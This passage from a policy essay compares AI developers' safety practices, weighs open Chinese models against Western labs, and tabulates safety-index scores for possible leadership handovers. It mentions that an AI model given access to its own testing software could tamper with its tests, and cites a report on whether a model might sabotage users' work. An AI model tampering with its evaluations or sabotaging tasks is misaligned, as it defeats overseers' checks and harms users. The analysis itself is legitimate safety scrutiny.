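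He largely leaves loss of control to other researchers because it may not be unique to Chinese systems. His case therefore gives little reason to expect a Chinese leader to handle that danger worse than an American one.

Others give more weight to the benefits of Chinese models. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) estimates that they offer about 90% of the capabilities of American ones at a fraction of the cost, and users can adapt them. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. These benefits are real, but a developer could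 provide most of them and still test its models before publishing them. CNAS itself published a commentary in August arguing that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests.

### Western care after a bust

Competition and lack of money can make any developer less careful, and today's leaders might not keep their standards in a downturn. Anthropic was cutting corners even while money was plentiful. It admits in the system card for Opus 4.6 that staff used the model to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with bad intentions could have used that access to tamper with its own tests. Anthropic found no sign of such intentions and thought the risk was small, but it expects the problem to grow.

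Anthropic's tests were also becoming too easy for its models. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on one hacking benchmark, so that benchmark could not measure how much more dangerous the next model would be. Anthropic's framework set no formal threshold for hacking. Anthropic also used automated tests to rule out that a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Opus 4.6 passed most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do that work. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but wrote that the system for making such decisions "has broken down" and that every other company's system was worse.

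Anthropic responded to the uncertainty by publishing a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The nonprofit METR (2026) reviewed the original report and a revised version from March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text along the lines of the revision. No Chinese developer has published anything comparable.

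This kind of work would be at risk in a bust. A company short of cash would probably keep the filters its customers expect and the documents the law requires, but it might cut expert trials in virology and long outside reviews, which cost money and bring in no revenue. The leading three companies have also reserved the right to relax some of their precautions if competitors do not match them, and a company fighting for survival would find it easy to decide that this condition had been met.

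A shortage of money could also help safety. A company that can't afford to train a new model has no new dangers to test for, and slower releases give testers more time. The worst outcome would be if a company kept racing on a smaller budget, because it would probably cut testing before training.

A new leader would face the same pressures. State banks might be more patient than American investors, but they can't remove competition. If Moonshot took the lead, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai would be close behind, and each would have reason to release early. The fair comparison is therefore between a Chinese leader under pressure from its rivals and a Western company weakened by the bust. The gap in safety practice between those two would probably be smaller than the gap between Chinese and Western developers today, though nobody can say by how much.

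### Who replaces whom

The effect of a handover also depends on which developer is replaced and which replaces it. The table uses the AI Safety Index's Summer 2026 scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Each figure is the replacement's score minus that of the developer it replaces, so a negative number means a drop in graded safety practice.

| Company replaced | By Meta (1.32) | By Z.ai (0.88) | By xAI (0.65) | By DeepSeek (0.47) |
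|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2.66) | −1.34 | −1.78 | −2.01 | −2.19 |
| OpenAI (2.28) | −0.96 | −1.40 | −1.63 | −1.81 |
| Google DeepMind (2.01) | −0.69 | −1.13 | −1.36 | −1.54 |
| xAI (0.65) | +0.67 | +0.23 | – | −0.18 |

The Chinese company Z.ai scores 0.88, so replacing Anthropic (2.66) with it would be a large step down, while replacing xAI (0.65) with it would be a small step up. Any successor in the table, including the two American ones, would score lower than any of the leading three.

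These scores are averages of letter grades, so they don't measure amounts of risk. Anthropic's score is three times Z.ai's, but that doesn't mean its models are three times safer. Moving from an F to a D might prevent far more harm than moving from a C to a B, or far less.

The average also hides which areas of safety a company handles well. Z.ai has a higher average than xAI because its grade for current harms is much better, but xAI has slightly better grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks. Someone worried mainly about biological weapons might therefore prefer xAI to keep its place.

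Risk depends on how capable a model is as well as on how careful its developer is. A careless developer with a weak model may do less damage than a careful one with a very powerful model, and the index does not adjust its scores for capability. If the leading American developers stopped and Z.ai took the lead, the best model in development would at first be less capable than the Americans' best had been. The danger from poor practice would grow as Z.ai's models surpassed the American ones.

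One company's risk adds to another's rather than replacing it. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are already on people's computers, and a change of leader would not remove them. It would mainly change where each new ability appeared first and how long defenders had before attackers could download a model with that ability.
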